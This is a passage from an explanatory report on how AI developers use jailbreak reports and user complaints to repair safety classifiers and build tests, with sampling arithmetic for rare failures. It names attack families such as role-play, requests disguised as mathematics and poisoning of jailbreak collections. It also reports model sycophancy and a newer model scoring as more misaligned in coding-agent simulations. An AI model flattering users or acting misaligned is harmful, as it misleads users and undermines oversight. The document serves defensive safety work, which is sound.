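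The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. For a new kind of gambling request, the model also writes harmless questions on the same subject, such as how to discourage someone from gambling, so the classifier can't succeed just by blocking the topic. The repair raised the share of harmful gambling requests the classifier caught from 43% to 99%, and cut the share of harmless ones it wrongly blocked from 18% to 1.5%. With role-play, the classifier's main fault was overblocking. It blocked 67% of harmless requests before the repair and under 2% afterward.

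A new version goes live only if it passes two checks. It must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, measured by F1, which penalises both missed threats and false alarms. It also mustn't lose more than five points on any threat that Sangfor has already dealt with. The second check can't detect damage to defences against threats that nobody has reported. The last stage of the role-play repair raised the scores for all the earlier threats but lowered the score from 73 to 69 for requests disguised as mathematics, an attack that Sangfor hadn't yet added to its checks.

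Other researchers have tried to automate the discovery of new attacks as well as the repair. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) proposes a classifier that updates itself when requests look unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it, it never reacted to two of their six threats, both of them forms of misinformation, because they looked like ordinary text. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier against an automated attacker that keeps changing its methods, and reports that the classifier catches 95.0% of unsafe content on average across nine benchmarks, though those benchmarks can't include attacks that people have yet to invent.

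*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for public collections of jailbreaks and adds the popular ones to its records without human help. Choosing by popularity calls for caution, because Shen and colleagues (2023) found that by November of that year the less popular families of prompts worked better than the popular ones. An attacker could also plant misleading examples in a public collection. Sangfor keeps a person at the start of each round partly to prevent such poisoning.

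### Building tests from real conversations

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) was an early large-scale attempt to use public jailbreaks to improve model safety. The researchers identified the tactics in real users' jailbreaks, first by hand and then with GPT-4. They used these tactics to build the WildJailbreak dataset, which has separate examples for training and testing models. Tactics are more useful than a list of old prompts because a developer can apply each one to new requests.

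OpenAI made a similar change to its tests. By the time it released GPT-5 in August 2025, its models scored close to perfect on its standard set of forbidden requests, and OpenAI said the set no longer usefully measured progress. It introduced harder tests called Production Benchmarks, which draw on real ChatGPT conversations, and still used them for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health, built around cases its existing models handled badly.

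Tests made from an old model's failures tend to make the new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of prompts, but on different ones. On a test built entirely from the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%, even though users would find them equally reliable. The test would show that the old faults had gone, but not whether new ones had replaced them. A developer therefore also needs a sample of ordinary conversations, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for "challenging" and "representative" prompts.

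To test a new model on representative conversations, OpenAI has it answer real past conversations again before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports using about 1.3 million conversations and says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The method can therefore show whether common faults have returned, but not rare ones.

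Agents are harder to test by replaying old sessions, because a replay could edit real files or send real messages. For coding agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, using the original session and code. A judge asked to tell the imitation from the real session mistook the imitation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With a simpler version of the imitation, the figure was 11.6%.

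User complaints also become test material. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, that OpenAI tests for made-up facts on real conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI also added a sycophancy test after the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists scores on this test of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main model and 4 for its reasoning model, where lower is better. The improvement is large, but the test uses a fixed set of conversations, so it may not detect flattery that users notice only after several days.

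### What a report can do to a risk estimate

Suppose a developer tests 10,000 random messages without a failure, which gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, and then receives five reports of failures. The developer would be wrong to combine these into a failure rate of 5 in 10,005, because the people who sent the reports may have tried 50 prompts or 50,000. They also chose what to try, so they may have concentrated on messages that ordinary users almost never send.

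Anthropic measures how many serious weaknesses its testers find per thousand queries, and reports 0.00505 for its January 2026 classifiers, or about one per 198,000 queries. This rate is useful for comparing classifiers that equally skilled people have attacked for similar lengths of time. But it doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because ordinary users aren't trying to defeat the classifiers.

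One verified example of a model recommending a tenfold overdose disproves a developer's claim that this never happens, no matter how many replies without the error the developer has collected. The same example would not disprove a claim that the failure rate is below 0.03%. A report can also reveal a kind of failure that the developer had never measured, such as errors with decimal commas, and so give it a new category to test.

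Reports also help a developer decide where to take a new sample. Once the developer knows about the decimal commas, it can search its traffic for real questions about infant doses that contain one. Suppose 2 messages in a million fit that description. The developer collects 500 of them, has the model answer each one, and finds that 30 answers (6%) are wrong by a factor of ten.

share of traffic in the region × failure rate within it = 0.000002 × 0.06 = 0.00000012

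If the model received a billion messages a day, it would give about 120 dangerous answers daily. A random sample of all traffic would need about 25 million messages to have a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous answer. The targeted sample needs only 500 graded answers, plus an automatic search through about a quarter of a day's messages.

The 500 questions have to come from real traffic, because the nurse's own questions would give the failure rate only for the weights and medicine strengths the nurse happened to pick. The search must also find most of the relevant messages. If it misses half of them, and those fail just as often, the true figure is 240 a day. The estimate applies only to this region, so the model's overall rate of dangerous medical answers may be much higher.

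### Whether fixes reach later models and other developers

A developer that replaces a model can usually keep the classifier or instructions used with it and reuse the same training examples. But old repairs become less effective as attackers change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a detector trained on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own past decisions kept the miss rate at about 0.3%, with one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts, and required no human labels after the first month. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, and the researchers expect it to fail against a completely new technique.

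New models can also do worse than their predecessors. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on one of OpenAI's safety tests, where GPT-5.4 had scored 99.8%, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. In its simulation of coding agents, OpenAI also found GPT-5.5 more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A developer that keeps a test and reruns it on each new model can see such a decline before release, but still has to decide whether to delay the model.

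Fixing one company's classifier doesn't protect another company's users. Ming and colleagues tested eight openly available classifiers from other developers, and none scored above 79 on the requests disguised as mathematics. Sangfor's repaired classifier scored 97, but the comparison favours it because Sangfor had trained it on that attack. The researchers have published their test sets, so other developers can look for the same weaknesses.

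Developers may also disagree about what needs fixing. None of the eight classifiers scored above 28 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, one of the six threats. A Chinese company's customers may want such messages blocked, while a developer elsewhere may consider many of them ordinary political argument.

Outsiders can do some checking without a company's private records. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 public WildChat conversations in place of recent ChatGPT traffic. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for the private data. These estimates are accurate enough to show whether a common fault has spread to another company's model, but the sample is far too small to detect rare ones.

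The nurse's finding would be easy to share, directly or through a coordination centre, because nobody could misuse it. Model B, from another company, had also given wrong doses in 9 of 200 Portuguese replies. Its developer could use the same test questions straight away, but might need a different fix because the two models may fail for different reasons.
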